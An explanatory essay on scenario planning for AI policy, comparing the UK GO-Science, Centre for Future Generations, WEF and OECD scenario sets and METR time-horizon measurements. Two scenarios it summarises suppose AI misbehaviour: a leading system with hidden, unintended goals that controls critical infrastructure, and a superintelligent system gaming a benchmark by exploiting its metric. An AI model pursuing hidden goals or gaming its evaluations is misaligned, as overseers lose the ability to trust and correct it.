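# Scenario exercises for AI risk and deployment: methods, findings and limits

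## What a scenario exercise is and what it holds fixed

In a scenario exercise, people describe several possible futures and work out what each would mean for a decision that someone has to make now. Governments, central banks, international bodies and research groups use the method for artificial intelligence because nobody can say with confidence how capable AI systems will become, who will control them or how fast firms will adopt them. A *scenario* is an internally consistent description of one possible future, used to explore a "what if" question. Its writers need not believe that it will happen. A *scenario set* is the group of scenarios, usually three to five, used in one exercise, such as the five in *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) by GO-Science, the British government's science office.

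Unlike a scenario writer, a forecaster commits to what will happen, or to a probability of it, and events can prove the forecaster wrong. In the summer of 1981, the median of five prominent forecasts was that the American economy would grow by 2.1% in 1982, but it shrank by 1.8%. Wack (1985), in *Scenarios*, used that miss to argue against relying on forecasts at all. He thought forecasts were dangerous because they are right fairly often. Most assume that tomorrow will look like today, so they fail when major changes occur, which is when people need them most.

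Unlike forecasters, scenario writers don't risk being proved wrong. If 2030 resembles none of their scenarios, they can say that they never predicted any of them. That is fair, but it makes them hard to hold accountable. A *conditional forecast* falls between a scenario and a forecast. It gives a probability or estimate that applies only if a stated scenario comes about, such as "if AI progress stalls in 2027, there is an 80% chance that unemployment in 2030 will be below 6%". It can be checked against events only if the condition comes true.

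### Future worlds and event chains

Specialists disagree about what "scenario" means. *Defining scenario* (2018) cites a complaint from 1991, much repeated since, that few techniques in futures studies have caused as much confusion as the scenario. In work on AI, people use the word for two different things.

A scenario can describe a whole future world, meaning the state of technology, jobs, security and diplomacy in some later year, or it can describe an *event chain*, also called a risk scenario, which is an ordered series of steps from a hazard to a concrete harm. For example, thieves copy the files of a powerful model, remove its safeguards, use it to find a flaw in a water company's control software, and cut off a city's supply. A future world leaves open how any one accident unfolds, while an event chain usually leaves the rest of the world much as it is today. Readers can look for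 a step to block in an event chain, but with a future world they have to consider how to live in it.

Both uses date back at least to the Cold War. Hudson Institute's *The Use of Scenarios*, a text from that period, first describes a scenario as a chain of events, "a hypothetical sequence of events that could lead plausibly to the situation envisaged", and then adds that other scenarios can sketch the development of a nation, a culture or the whole world.

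### The form of a finding

Every finding of a scenario exercise has the same form, which is that if the fixed assumptions hold and scenario *s* occurs, then option *a* has outcome *Y*. The findings can be set out in a table with a row for each option, a column for each scenario and an outcome in each cell. The fixed assumptions apply to every cell. An analyst may look for an option that is tolerable in every scenario, or for the scenario in which a favoured plan fails. A *stress test* is a calculation or exercise that puts a policy or institution through a fixed adverse scenario to see where it fails. GO-Science gives policy teams the question "if the world looked like this, what would it mean for my area?"

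A *fixed assumption* is anything that stays the same in every scenario of a set. AI exercises commonly fix an end date. Many also fix policy by assuming that the government does nothing new, because a scenario that already includes the policy response is no use for testing policies. Some fix the level of AI capability and vary how society reacts to it. Some fix the behaviour of rivals, so that other states and companies carry on as before whatever the government under study does.

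Analysts vary the *critical uncertainties*, the factors they judge both important and hard to predict. The British exercise has six: capability, access to models, security, adoption, labour displacement and global cooperation. No natural boundary separates critical uncertainties from fixed assumptions, and one team often fixes a factor that another varies. The choice matters because people can't learn anything from an exercise about the factors it holds fixed. If an exercise assumes that rivals never respond, for example, a policy whose main effect is to provoke them will seem to have no drawbacks.

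Suppose a labour ministry runs a retraining scheme with 200,000 places a year (the numbers here are invented). Its analysts fix an end date of 2030 and assume no new policy. In one of their scenarios, firms automate clerical work quickly and a million people lose their jobs in one year. The analysts find that, under those conditions, the scheme has room for one displaced worker in five. A newspaper then reports that AI will destroy a million jobs by 2030 and that the ministry's scheme will fail four in five of the people affected.

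The newspaper has dropped two conditions. Omitting the scenario turns a supposition, to which nobody attached a probability, into a prediction. The omission of "no new policy" is harder to notice and probably worse, because the calculation assumed that the ministry would read the result and do nothing about it. The analysts found that the scheme has no slack for a shock of that size, which is true even if the shock never comes.

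*Exposure* is how much a policy, organisation or group stands to lose or gain if a scenario happens. The ministry's exposure to fast automation is 800,000 people without a place, while a roofing firm may have almost none. Analysts can estimate exposure without judging how likely the scenario is, which is a large part of the method's appeal.

The *reference case* is the scenario in which present trends or policies continue, and analysts compare the other scenarios against it. Readers need to know what it contains to interpret those comparisons. For example, if the economy grows by 10% in the reference case, an economy that ends up "3% below the reference case" has still grown by nearly 7%. AI makes the reference case harder to define because the present trend is itself one of rapid change. Even if policies stay as they are, or capabilities keep growing as they have been, next year can look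 very different from this year.

### From RAND to Shell

Most accounts trace scenario planning to Herman Kahn at the RAND Corporation, the American defence research organisation, according to *Scenario planning* by SRI, a research institute that later sold the technique to companies. Kahn studied nuclear war, and Farsight's *The Eccentric World of Herman Kahn* reports that his book *On Thermonuclear War* describes a series of hypothetical wars, estimating the casualties and describing how the survivors would live and rebuild. He had no series of past nuclear wars to extrapolate from. The Hudson Institute text gives this as one reason for writing scenarios, which serve as artificial case histories where real ones are scarce.

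The same text responds to the objection that scenarios may be so far from reality that they mislead. It argues that a scenario is not meant to predict, and that critics cannot be sure it departs from a reality nobody has seen yet. That defence is too generous, since it would protect any story. But the text adds that a scenario should start from a reasonable version of the present, and that the people in it should behave as decision-makers plausibly would. It also acknowledges that scenarios may help little or not at all with possibilities they leave out.

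Pierre Wack, an economist who headed the business environment division in Royal Dutch/Shell's planning department from 1971 to 1981, brought the method into business. His colleagues in Shell's French company already knew Kahn's approach. They built four scenarios by combining two uncertainties, whether natural gas would be plentiful or scarce and whether France would liberalise its oil market. The scenarios disappointed Wack because the obvious uncertainties produced only obvious strategies that conflicted with one another.

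Shell's head office then tried a set of four scenarios. One was "surprise-free", a continuation of the company's existing plan. The other three assumed, respectively, a tripling of the oil-producing governments' tax take, a period of low economic growth, and a shift towards coal and nuclear power. All four assumed that the producing governments would raise their take in 1975, when an agreement signed in Teheran came up for renegotiation. The senior managers could do nothing with the set, and Wack blamed its design. He reasoned that they dealt with uncertainty every time they decided where to drill, but there they had geological theory to structure it, while the scenarios gave them no basis for judgement.

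For 1972, Shell's planners wrote two families of scenarios. In one, a disruption of the oil supply came with the 1975 renegotiation. The other assumed there would be enough oil, to show managers how much their expansion plans took for granted. One scenario in this second family required Saudi Arabia to pump 24 million barrels a day by 1985, Africa 13 million, and Alaska and Canada 6 million. Wack called this plainly impossible, and the planners meant it to be. Anyone who overlooked the assumption of enough oil would have concluded that Shell expected 24 million barrels a day from the Saudis.

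Shell's planners had the direction of the disruption right, but it came in the autumn of 1973, two years before the date in their scenarios. By Wack's estimate, no more than a third of the company's critical decision centres had acted on the 1972 scenarios, and it took a redesigned set in 1973, followed by the oil embargo, to convince most of the rest. This is the best-known success in the field, but it is a single company's case, described twelve years later by the man who ran the work, with no comparison to show how Shell would have done without the scenarios.

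### Why so few scenarios

Analysts use scenarios under *deep uncertainty*, which means they cannot agree on the probabilities, the model or the list of possible outcomes. A roulette wheel is uncertain but not deeply so, because everyone agrees on the possible numbers and their odds. The definition in RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* also covers disagreement about how to value the outcomes. According to i2Insights' *Managing deep uncertainty*, people in this position can list plausible futures but cannot rank them by likelihood or importance. Whether they should attach rough probabilities anyway is disputed.

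Even if analysts cannot rank the possible futures, they cannot study them all, because the number of combinations grows quickly. Six uncertainties with two outcomes each give 2⁶ = 64 combinations, and with five outcomes each they give 15,625. In *morphological analysis*, analysts list every combination and remove those that contradict themselves, such as a world in which AI stops improving at today's level yet outperforms every expert. This usually still leaves far more combinations than anyone can use.

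Scenario sets are also kept small so that people can write and use them. Wack's French team found that describing four scenarios in the detail of a normal company plan would almost quadruple their work, and he later judged his own 1972 set of six "far too many". *A perceptive and persistent pioneer* (2001) records his advice to write three scenarios and never more than four. He also warned against three that differ along a single dimension, because readers will pick the middle one. Low, medium and high paths for AI progress encourage readers to treat the medium path as a forecast and the other two as the margin on either side.

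Other designs use more scenarios. Gruetzemacher and Paradice (2019), in *Alternative Techniques for Mapping Paths to HLAI*, say that traditional techniques use two to eight, while scenario network mapping uses 30 to 50, drawn as points in a diagram and joined by causal arrows. So the usual three to five reflects how many scenarios a room of busy officials can keep in mind, and is not evidence that the future can take only three to five forms.

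### What limits a scenario

Some things about the future are already settled. Wack's example was monsoon rain on the Ganges. If heavy rain falls on the upper basin, the flood will reach Rishikesh within two days, Allahabad three or four days later and Benares two days after that. All scenarios for Benares that week must therefore include the flood, whatever else differs between them. The flood is predictable because there is a *physical baseline*, which consists of a measured starting state (the rain that has fallen) and physical laws that limit what can follow from it (water runs downhill, at a speed that hydrologists can calculate).

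The decline of Iran's oil reserves was close to a fixed element in Shell's scenarios. Shell's planners knew roughly how much oil Iran had and could add up production and likely discoveries. In every scenario, Iran's reserves fell steeply relative to its output, so the planners concluded that Iran would stop pushing for volume and start pushing for higher prices. The politics was a guess, but it was based on the physical fact that extraction depletes reserves.

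There are many measurements of AI but no comparable law for projecting them into the future. Many exercises use a statistic called the time horizon as their starting state.

### How METR measures a time horizon

An AI system's *time horizon* is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, normally 50% or 80%, with length measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025).

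The measurement starts with people. METR pays professionals, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of each task. Then, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes, an AI agent makes six separate attempts at every task. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* sets out the last step, in which METR fits a logistic curve to the results, with the probability of success falling as the logarithm of the human time rises:

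p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−b(ln h − ln t)))

Here t is the human time for a task, b is the steepness of the curve and h is the 50% horizon, since p is one half when t equals h. Setting p to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon, h / 4^(1/b), which is always shorter than h. If b is 1, a value chosen only for easy arithmetic, a model with a 50% horizon of four hours has an 80% horizon of one hour. METR does not publish a 99% horizon, because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could change the result a lot.

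A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, not to how long the system works alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, not the chance of success on each one. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and gave mixed results on the rest. The human times are for someone new to the job, like a freelance contractor who has never seen the project, so a two-hour task on METR's scale may take an experienced employee much less time.

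The figure is also imprecise, and a figure for one kind of work does not apply to another. In a January note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) put the historical error at about a factor of two in each direction and reported horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software. The figure is least reliable for long tasks. When METR (2026) expanded its collection to 228 tasks that same month, 31 were eight hours or longer, but it had timed people on only five of these, and the other 26 lengths were estimates. METR later marked every horizon above 16 hours on that collection as unreliable.

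Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published a revision in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The revision added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review. Gains continued on work that a computer can check, but when models designed new evaluations of AI systems, a task that called for judgement, METR's staff found none of the designs useful. A scenario writer who starts from a long horizon and also gives the system sound research judgement is therefore making a further assumption, and ought to list it with the others.

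## Scenarios written by expert panels

GO-Science used METR's time horizons as one source among many for its 2026 scenarios, and it warns that the high-capability scenarios are not extrapolated from any single benchmark. Much of the rest is expert judgement. Specialists and officials helped decide which factors mattered, which combinations of outcomes made sense and which of those to describe in full. GO-Science has published enough of the procedure for an outsider to follow it and see where it relied on judgement.

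### From 32 combinations to five

The Government Office for Science (GO-Science) built its first set of AI scenarios in 2023. The full report, *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), is dated January 2024 but came out in April 2025. GO-Science later said that over 70 experts took part. In an earlier paper on frontier AI, which drew on work between April and September 2023, it thanked over 50 experts.

The team chose five critical uncertainties: how capable AI would become, who would own and have access to it, how safe it would be, how widely people would use it, and how far states would cooperate. For each one, the team wrote two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030, giving 2⁵ = 32 combinations.

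GO-Science then shortened the list by morphological analysis, which lets analysts compare outcomes two at a time instead of reading 32 stories. Five uncertainties with two outcomes each give 40 pairs. When the analysts judge that two outcomes cannot occur together, they drop every combination containing that pair, which is eight of the 32. Four such judgements, suitably arranged, would leave exactly 13 combinations, the length of GO-Science's shortlist, so a few judgements can eliminate more than half the list. GO-Science does not say which pairs it excluded, and it may have made more than four exclusions.

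Experts then voted on the 13 candidates and kept the five they judged most diverse and informative, which the team wrote up as narratives. The analysts had checked combinations of extremes for consistency, but the narratives also used intermediate values, so they differed somewhat from the combinations that were checked. The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* scores each scenario from 1 to 5 on each uncertainty, and the one called "AI 'Wild West'" scores 3 for both capability and use.

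### The 2026 set

For the June 2026 set, GO-Science kept the framework but rewrote the evidence and the stories. It separated labour displacement from adoption, because how widely firms use AI and what happens to jobs are different questions. The framework then had six uncertainties, each on a five-point scale, giving 15,625 possible combinations. GO-Science does not describe a new round of sifting through that many combinations. Four of the five scenarios are based on the 2023 ones, and the fifth, Augmented Growth, was added to balance risks with opportunities. Thirteen government bodies sent people to the workshops, and 16 outside experts reviewed or advised on the work, including Shane Legg of Google DeepMind and the economist Diane Coyle.

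The scores are relative to what GO-Science thinks plausible for 2030. A 1 for capability still means systems substantially better than those of mid-2026, and a 5 for security still leaves some malicious use. These are the scores GO-Science prints at the head of each scenario (an annex gives Slow Burn a 2 for access instead of a 3):

| Scenario | Capability | Distribution and access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
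|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

In Slow Burn, progress slows after 2028, and firms adopt AI about as gradually as they adopted electricity in the early twentieth century. A market correction holds back growth for a while, and job losses are mostly confined to junior and routine roles.

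The Open Frontier scenario has the same slowdown, but open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, perform nearly as well as the best closed ones. Cheap models spread through technology, finance and professional services. Criminals also use them, and their attacks generally outpace the defences.

In the Augmented Growth scenario, AI matches the average person at most cognitive tasks, but law, custom and a shortage of computing power keep people involved in most work. Unemployment stays stable, real wages rise, and allied states agree on safety standards that the rest of the world only partly follows.

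In the Transformation Economy scenario, AI reaches the same capability in 2029, but firms hand whole projects to it, and two American companies supply the leading systems. Unemployment rises to recession levels, only half of the displaced workers find new jobs, and much of the profit leaves Britain.

In Take-Off, AI systems automate AI research, and from 2029 the best of them outperform experts at nearly all cognitive tasks. The leading system has hidden goals that its developers never intended, and it controls critical infrastructure during an arms race between the United States and China.

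Equally capable systems could leave employment stable or cause mass unemployment, as Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy illustrate. Both scenarios score 3 on capability, but they differ on all five other scores, so a reader cannot tell from them whether adoption, market concentration or the lack of cooperation causes the unemployment.

### What the British set assumes

Every scenario leaves out new policy from the UK government. One of the headline findings, that AI could cause serious and possibly existential harm, is likewise qualified by the phrase "without government intervention". Other governments can act in the scenarios. In Take-Off, for example, the American government forms a partnership with the leading companies and controls access to their best systems.

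The assumption is hard to keep. In Augmented Growth, allies including the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance to which Britain belongs, agree on safety standards. Public services have also been transformed in this scenario, and the British state runs or funds most of Britain's public services. A team testing a proposal for international standards, or for AI in hospitals, would find part of its policy already in place.

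GO-Science itself lists other weaknesses. Shortages of computing power, data and energy could limit AI in more of these futures than the stories suggest. Public trust could be one of the main influences on adoption, especially if distrust leads governments to intervene, but the no-policy rule excludes such intervention. The scenarios also give less attention to loneliness, job quality and inequality than to job losses.

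The most important caveat is that the scenarios generally assume higher capability brings higher adoption, because more reliable systems have more uses and earn more trust. GO-Science concedes that very capable AI could still be little used if access is restricted, or if laws, organisations and habits hinder adoption. Fewer people would then lose their jobs than one would expect from the capability score.

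One of the report's general findings is that AI capabilities will continue to increase. In the table, this is true of all five scenarios, but only because even the lowest point on the scale includes it, so it is an assumption of the exercise rather than a result. Another finding is that a few companies are expected to keep dominating the frontier market until 2030. This is not true in Open Frontier, where many companies and countries compete at the frontier. The finding may still be right, and GO-Science gives evidence for it in an annex, but it is best judged as a forecast.

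### The two-axis grid

In a simpler design, which needs neither the sifting nor the vote, the organisers pick two uncertainties, give each two outcomes and write a scenario for each of the four combinations. Wack's French team did this with gas supplies and the oil market. The World Economic Forum did the same in *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2026), where the uncertainties are whether AI progress is incremental or exponential and whether the workforce is ready for it. Exponential progress leads to "Supercharged Progress" if workers are ready and "The Age of Displacement" if they are not. Incremental progress leads to "Co-Pilot Economy" if workers are ready and "Stalled Progress" if they are not.

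Each corner has its own scenario, so no combination of the two factors is left out. Neighbouring corners differ on only one axis, which makes the scenarios much easier to compare than those in the British set. The organisers had already narrowed the possibilities when they chose two factors and left everything else to the storytelling.

The choice of axes also affects what a user can test. Workforce readiness depends partly on education and training policy, but because it is an axis, each scenario assumes a level of readiness. A ministry considering whether to expand its retraining scheme can use the grid to learn how much a ready workforce would be worth, but not whether the scheme would produce one.

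### The Centre for Future Generations' blend

*The future of AI*, from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, sorts five scenarios by whether AI-automated research makes progress fast or leaves it gradual, and by whether one dominant actor or several competing ones develop advanced AI. The scenarios are Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off, and each has two endings. The two variables allow only four combinations, so at least two scenarios share a combination and must differ in some other way.

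The Centre for Future Generations describes starting with 25 parameters and keeping nine that could change major decisions and are as causally independent of one another as possible. Each is a yes-or-no question with a threshold. The answer on automated research is yes if AI agents can speed up the whole process of AI research and development at least threefold, whether or not anyone uses them for it. The answer on strategic rivalry is yes if the American and Chinese governments have both launched big projects to beat the other, for instance with investments above $10 billion. These thresholds are somewhat arbitrary, but they make it much easier to check later what happened than a score such as 3 out of 5 for cooperation would.

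Nine yes-or-no questions make 512 combinations. The Centre ruled out pairs and triplets of answers that it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and the four exclusions it lists leave 210 combinations. The team then grouped these into about ten typical futures, asking which were "must-have" and whether changing one parameter altered the story. This grouping, which relied on judgement, reduced the set about twentyfold, while the exclusions cut it by a little more than half.

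Twenty experts from universities, civil society and government commented on the drafts. The Centre excluded people with direct ties to the industry, whereas GO-Science's reviewers included employees of Google DeepMind and IBM. The Centre also borrowed elements of the Delphi method, in which experts give judgements in several rounds and revise them after seeing the others' answers. The draft of Arms Race ended in open conflict, but reviewers argued that the rivals might instead settle into a long, tense standoff, so the published version has both endings.

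The Centre also attached numbers to its scenarios. The largest training run grows by a factor of 2.5 a year in Plateau and 3.5 in Take-off, with growth slowing over time in both. A second series gives scores on RE-Bench, a METR benchmark of seven machine-learning research tasks. A score of 1 matches a strong reference solution, and the theoretical maximum is about 2. In Take-off, a superintelligent system exceeds that maximum by exploiting the metric. These figures help readers compare the scenarios, but they are not evidence for them, because the team derived the figures largely from the scenarios themselves.

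Two separate teams arrived at similar futures, including a plateau, a concentrated market and a runaway acceleration, but the teams were not fully independent. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence and Hamish Hobbs advised both. The first British set came out while the Centre's own project was under way, and the Centre took this as validation of its choice of method. Some of the agreement probably reflects a small community of people who read and review one another's scenarios.

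### What a consistency check can rule out

The Centre uses "inconsistent" broadly in its four exclusions. One removes worlds in which powerful open-weight models exist without large-scale misuse. The Centre says that such worlds are plausible, but it dropped them because misuse matters more for policy and the set had to stay small. Another removes an arms race without automated AI research, on the theory that governments would not treat AI as a top security priority without the prospect of exponential gains. Someone who thinks that prestige or fear is enough to start a race would keep this combination.

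The Centre rules out scenarios in which one developer leads all its competitors by a year or more while America's lead over China is under a year, unless there is an international agreement. This rule assumes that the leading developer is American, in which case the two conditions contradict each other. If the leader is Chinese, both can be true, because America is behind and so has no lead. The rule therefore excludes scenarios in which a Chinese company leads by a year or more, which the Centre may consider unlikely but which are logically possible.

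Cross-impact balance is a more formal version of the check. Experts score how strongly each outcome promotes or hinders every outcome on the other uncertainties, usually from −3 to +3. For a given combination, the analyst adds up the influences on each outcome:

score(x) = sum of the influences on x from the outcomes chosen for all the other uncertainties

A combination of outcomes is consistent if, for every uncertainty, the chosen outcome scores at least as high as its alternatives. The Cascade Institute's *Polycrisis Core Model v2.5 technical synopsis of results* (2025) applies this test to the state of the world in 2040, using 45 possible outcomes across 11 uncertainties. These outcomes form 4.05 million combinations, of which only a very small number are consistent.

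The calculation is exact, but its inputs are expert opinions. Suppose (with invented numbers) that high capability adds 2 to high adoption and takes 2 from low adoption, while poor security takes 1 from high adoption and adds 1 to low. High adoption then scores 1 and low adoption scores −1, so the analyst rules out a world of capable, insecure and little-used AI. If the experts decide security matters more and raise its influence from 1 to 3, high adoption scores −1 and low adoption scores 1. The analyst would then keep the little-used world and rule out the widely used one instead.

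GO-Science's scenarios in effect give two answers to whether highly capable but unsafe AI would be widely used. Its 2023 scenario "Unpredictable Advanced AI" has scores of 5 for capability, 1 for safety and only 2 for use. Its 2026 scenario "Take-Off" also has 5 for capability and 1 for security, but 4 for adoption. According to the 2026 annex, people trust insecure systems less and so use them less. In Take-Off, an arms race and economic pressure override that tendency. Both scenarios are internally consistent, so no one could use a consistency check to choose between them.

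Much of the annex works like this. According to the annex, low cooperation weakens security, but poor security could also push countries to cooperate. Take-Off uses the first link and Augmented Growth uses the second. When analysts can defend a causal link in either direction, a competent writer can make almost any combination coherent. The check does catch contradictions, and it usefully forces a team to explain why one thing would lead to another, but passing it is weak evidence that a future could happen.

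*AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (2026), a preprint on net-zero and similar transitions that has not yet been peer reviewed, proposes using an AI model to simulate the experts. It describes conventional scenario-writing as costly, often limited in consistency and range of views, and rarely stress-tested. In the proposed method, the simulated experts agree on the possible outcomes and how these influence one another, and the model feeds those judgements into a cross-impact calculation. This could make it easier to repeat an exercise under many different judgements and see which results hold. It would not add evidence about the future, because the simulated experts can draw only on what the model learned in training or finds in its sources.

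### What the vote selects for

GO-Science's experts voted for scenarios that were diverse and informative, not for the likeliest ones, and likelihood was outside the scope of the 2026 report. The Centre for Future Generations considered giving probabilities and decided against it. Readers therefore can't work out the odds of an outcome by counting the scenarios that include it. Unemployment reaches recession levels or worse in two of the five British scenarios, but that does not mean the risk is 40%. The experts might have kept these two because they were likely, or because they were unlikely and departments had no plans for them.

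Voting is also an awkward way to choose a diverse set of scenarios. A voter can judge whether a single scenario is informative, but diversity depends on the whole set, and there are 1,287 ways to choose five scenarios from 13. The 2023 result suggests that this was a real difficulty. Two of the five winners had the highest score for capability and dealt with AI systems that pursue unintended goals. GO-Science later merged them because they overlapped, and used the free place for Augmented Growth.

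### Capable systems that few people use

As a side effect, the merger removed "Unpredictable Advanced AI", the 2023 scenario in which very capable systems saw little use, without a replacement. Every 2026 scenario with capability of 3 or more has adoption of at least 4. Nearly a quarter of the 15,625 combinations (3,750) have capability of 3 or more with adoption of 1 or 2. Many of these may be implausible for other reasons, but the set includes none of them. The health department used only the three high-capability scenarios when it adapted the set for its own planning, so every future it examined had adoption of 4 or 5.

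Neither of the other two designs separately represents a world in which AI advances quickly but employers hold back from using it. The Centre for Future Generations originally included rapid uptake of AI as a parameter, but dropped it because it considered uptake a consequence of other factors, including capability. The World Economic Forum's grid has no axis for adoption.

There is a reasonable argument for leaving out the case where AI is very capable but adoption is low. If AI can do a job far more cheaply than a person, firms that use it should outcompete firms that don't, and GO-Science expects some to accept legal risks in order to move early, so low adoption would not last long. But a gap between capability and adoption already exists, and nobody knows how quickly it will close. According to the annex, only about one in four businesses use AI as of 2026, and in those that do, fewer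 than a third of employees use it. The annex also cites research by Anthropic that finds actual use is a fraction of what the systems could feasibly do.

The omission matters most for policies about adoption, such as a programme that helps firms and hospitals overcome legal and organisational obstacles to using AI. In Slow Burn, the technology's limits reduce what such a programme can achieve, and in Transformation Economy, firms rush to adopt AI without it. The programme would be most useful if AI were very capable but ordinary obstacles kept it out of use, and a department working through the five scenarios would not encounter that case.

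GO-Science's current set also has no scenario in which AI outperforms experts and works as intended. Take-Off, the only one with AI that outperforms experts, has the lowest scores for security and cooperation. Its 2023 version, "Advanced AI on a Knife Edge", combined the highest capability with a 4 for safety, but GO-Science lowered that score to 1 in Take-Off to match the scenario's themes more accurately. If a plan fails in Take-Off, its owners cannot easily tell whether extreme capability or loss of control caused the failure.

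### Does a set need to cover every case?

Defenders of the method would say these criticisms apply the wrong standard. GO-Science states that its scenarios are not exhaustive and that it wrote them to stretch policymakers and challenge their assumptions. It expects the real future to mix elements of several. The Centre for Future Generations describes its scenarios as diverse starting points for policy planning. Five memorable stories may be better than a 200-line spreadsheet at making planners question a complacent plan.

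This answer is good when a team is looking for weaknesses in a plan, but much weaker when the plan survives. If the plan fails in Open Frontier, the team has found a weakness, however many other futures the set omits. GO-Science also offers the scenarios as a way to "identify robust policies", but success in all five shows only that a policy can cope with those five. If no scenario separates high capability from high adoption, the exercise won't reveal that a plan depends on the two going together.

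Users can add some of the missing combinations themselves. GO-Science encourages departments to write their own versions of the scenarios and recommends asking what would happen if a trend they expect to continue did not. A team could take Transformation Economy, reduce the adoption score from 5 to 1, and work out what else would have to change. The team would first have to notice that this combination was missing, most easily by reading down the columns of the score table as well as across the rows.

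## Scenarios drawn from capability trends

GO-Science and the Centre for Future Generations set the capability levels in their scenarios mostly by judgement. A team can also start from a measured trend and vary its pace. The clearest example comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) describes four scenarios using evidence up to October 2025.

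In the "Progress Stalls" scenario, the best systems of 2030 can do roughly what those of 2025 could, although firms keep finding uses for them. In "Progress Slows", AI handles well-defined tasks that take a person hours or days. In "Progress Continues", it carries out many month-long professional tasks, provided the work is entirely digital. In "Progress Accelerates", it matches or surpasses people at most or all cognitive work. Each scenario has a historical analogue. The analogue for "Progress Stalls" is the passenger aircraft, which got much faster from 1930 to 1960 and then stayed at about 500 knots.

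The team did not assign probabilities to the scenarios. The experts it consulted expected something like Progress Slows or Progress Continues, but all of them thought a wide range of outcomes was plausible. Wack's warning about scenarios that differ along one dimension applies here. Four scenarios have no single middle one, but readers can still settle on the middle two. Using one dimension does avoid a weakness of the British set, because if a plan survives Progress Slows but fails in Progress Continues, its owners know that faster AI progress caused the failure.

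The OECD says on its page for *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* that the paper contributed "empirical foresight" to the safety assessment in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. That report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reviews the evidence on AI risks. Hobbs and colleagues in turn thank its writing team for input, and Bengio was one of their outside experts. Hobbs is also the adviser shared by the British and Brussels teams, so the OECD scenarios are not independent of theirs either.

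### Nine abilities on a five-point scale

The OECD team describes each scenario with the organisation's AI Capability Indicators, which rate AI on nine human abilities. AI researchers, psychologists and other experts developed the scale, on which 5 is roughly human level. When the OECD published the indicators in mid-2025, it rated the best systems of late 2024 at 2 or 3 on everything. The scores for 2030 are hypothetical:

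| Ability | Late 2024, and Progress Stalls | Progress Slows | Progress Continues | Progress Accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Social interaction | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Problem solving | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Creativity | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Vision | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Physical manipulation | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
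| Robotic intelligence | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Metacognition here means a system's ability to check its own reasoning and calibrate its confidence. Robotic intelligence means acting independently in a natural environment, whereas physical manipulation covers only handling objects.

The scale is coarse. In the Progress Stalls scenario, AI levels off after 2025, yet the scores are the same as those for late 2024. During 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Either that year's gains were too narrow to change any of the nine scores, or the late 2024 scores were already out of date.

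All four scenarios also assume that the abilities keep improving at roughly their present rates relative to one another. Eight variants, two for each scenario, relax this assumption. "Forgetful AI", for instance, takes Progress Continues and lowers the scores for memory, social interaction and problem solving, on the reasoning that a system unable to retain what it learns will also be worse at dealing with people. "Digital-Only AI" lowers the scores for vision and the two physical abilities. The variants are useful for testing a plan that depends on one ability, such as a care-robot programme that would do badly if progress were purely digital.

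### The rules behind the curves

Annex D of the OECD paper adds numbers in the form of time horizons. The team treats them as one input among many, and they do not determine the scores in the table above. The starting point for software is GPT-5, released by OpenAI in August 2025, with a horizon of 26 minutes at 80% success and a doubling time of seven months. (For 50% success the annex gives 217 minutes in its text and 137 in a table. The 137 matches METR's own figure, so the 217 looks like a slip.)

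Each scenario then has its own rule. In Progress Continues, every doubling takes seven months. In Progress Slows, each takes 30% longer than the one before, and in Progress Accelerates each takes 10% less time. In Progress Stalls, the horizon stops at twice its starting value. If the first doubling takes the observed seven months, the *n*th takes

7 × k^(n−1) months,

with k equal to 1.3, 1 or 0.9 in the three scenarios that keep moving. When k is not 1, the time needed for n doublings is

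7 × (kⁿ − 1) / (k − 1) months.

Four doublings therefore take 28 months in Progress Continues, about 43 in Progress Slows and about 24 in Progress Accelerates.

Hobbs and colleagues apply the same rules to six other kinds of task, using horizons at 50% success that METR had compiled from other benchmarks. These are their starting values and some of their results for mid-2030:

| Kind of task | Horizon at the start | Doubling time | Mid-2030, Progress Slows | Mid-2030, Progress Continues |
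|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions | 741 minutes | 2.5 months | over 1 month | 1 month |
| Mathematics problems | 119 minutes | 2.9 months | 17 days | over 1 month |
| Software engineering | 137 minutes | 7 months | 2 days | 24 days |
| Driving | 93 minutes | 20 months | 10 hours | 1 day |
| Using a computer | 1.8 minutes | 4 months | 3 hours | over 1 month |
| Using websites | 2.5 minutes | 5 months | 1 hour | 14 days |
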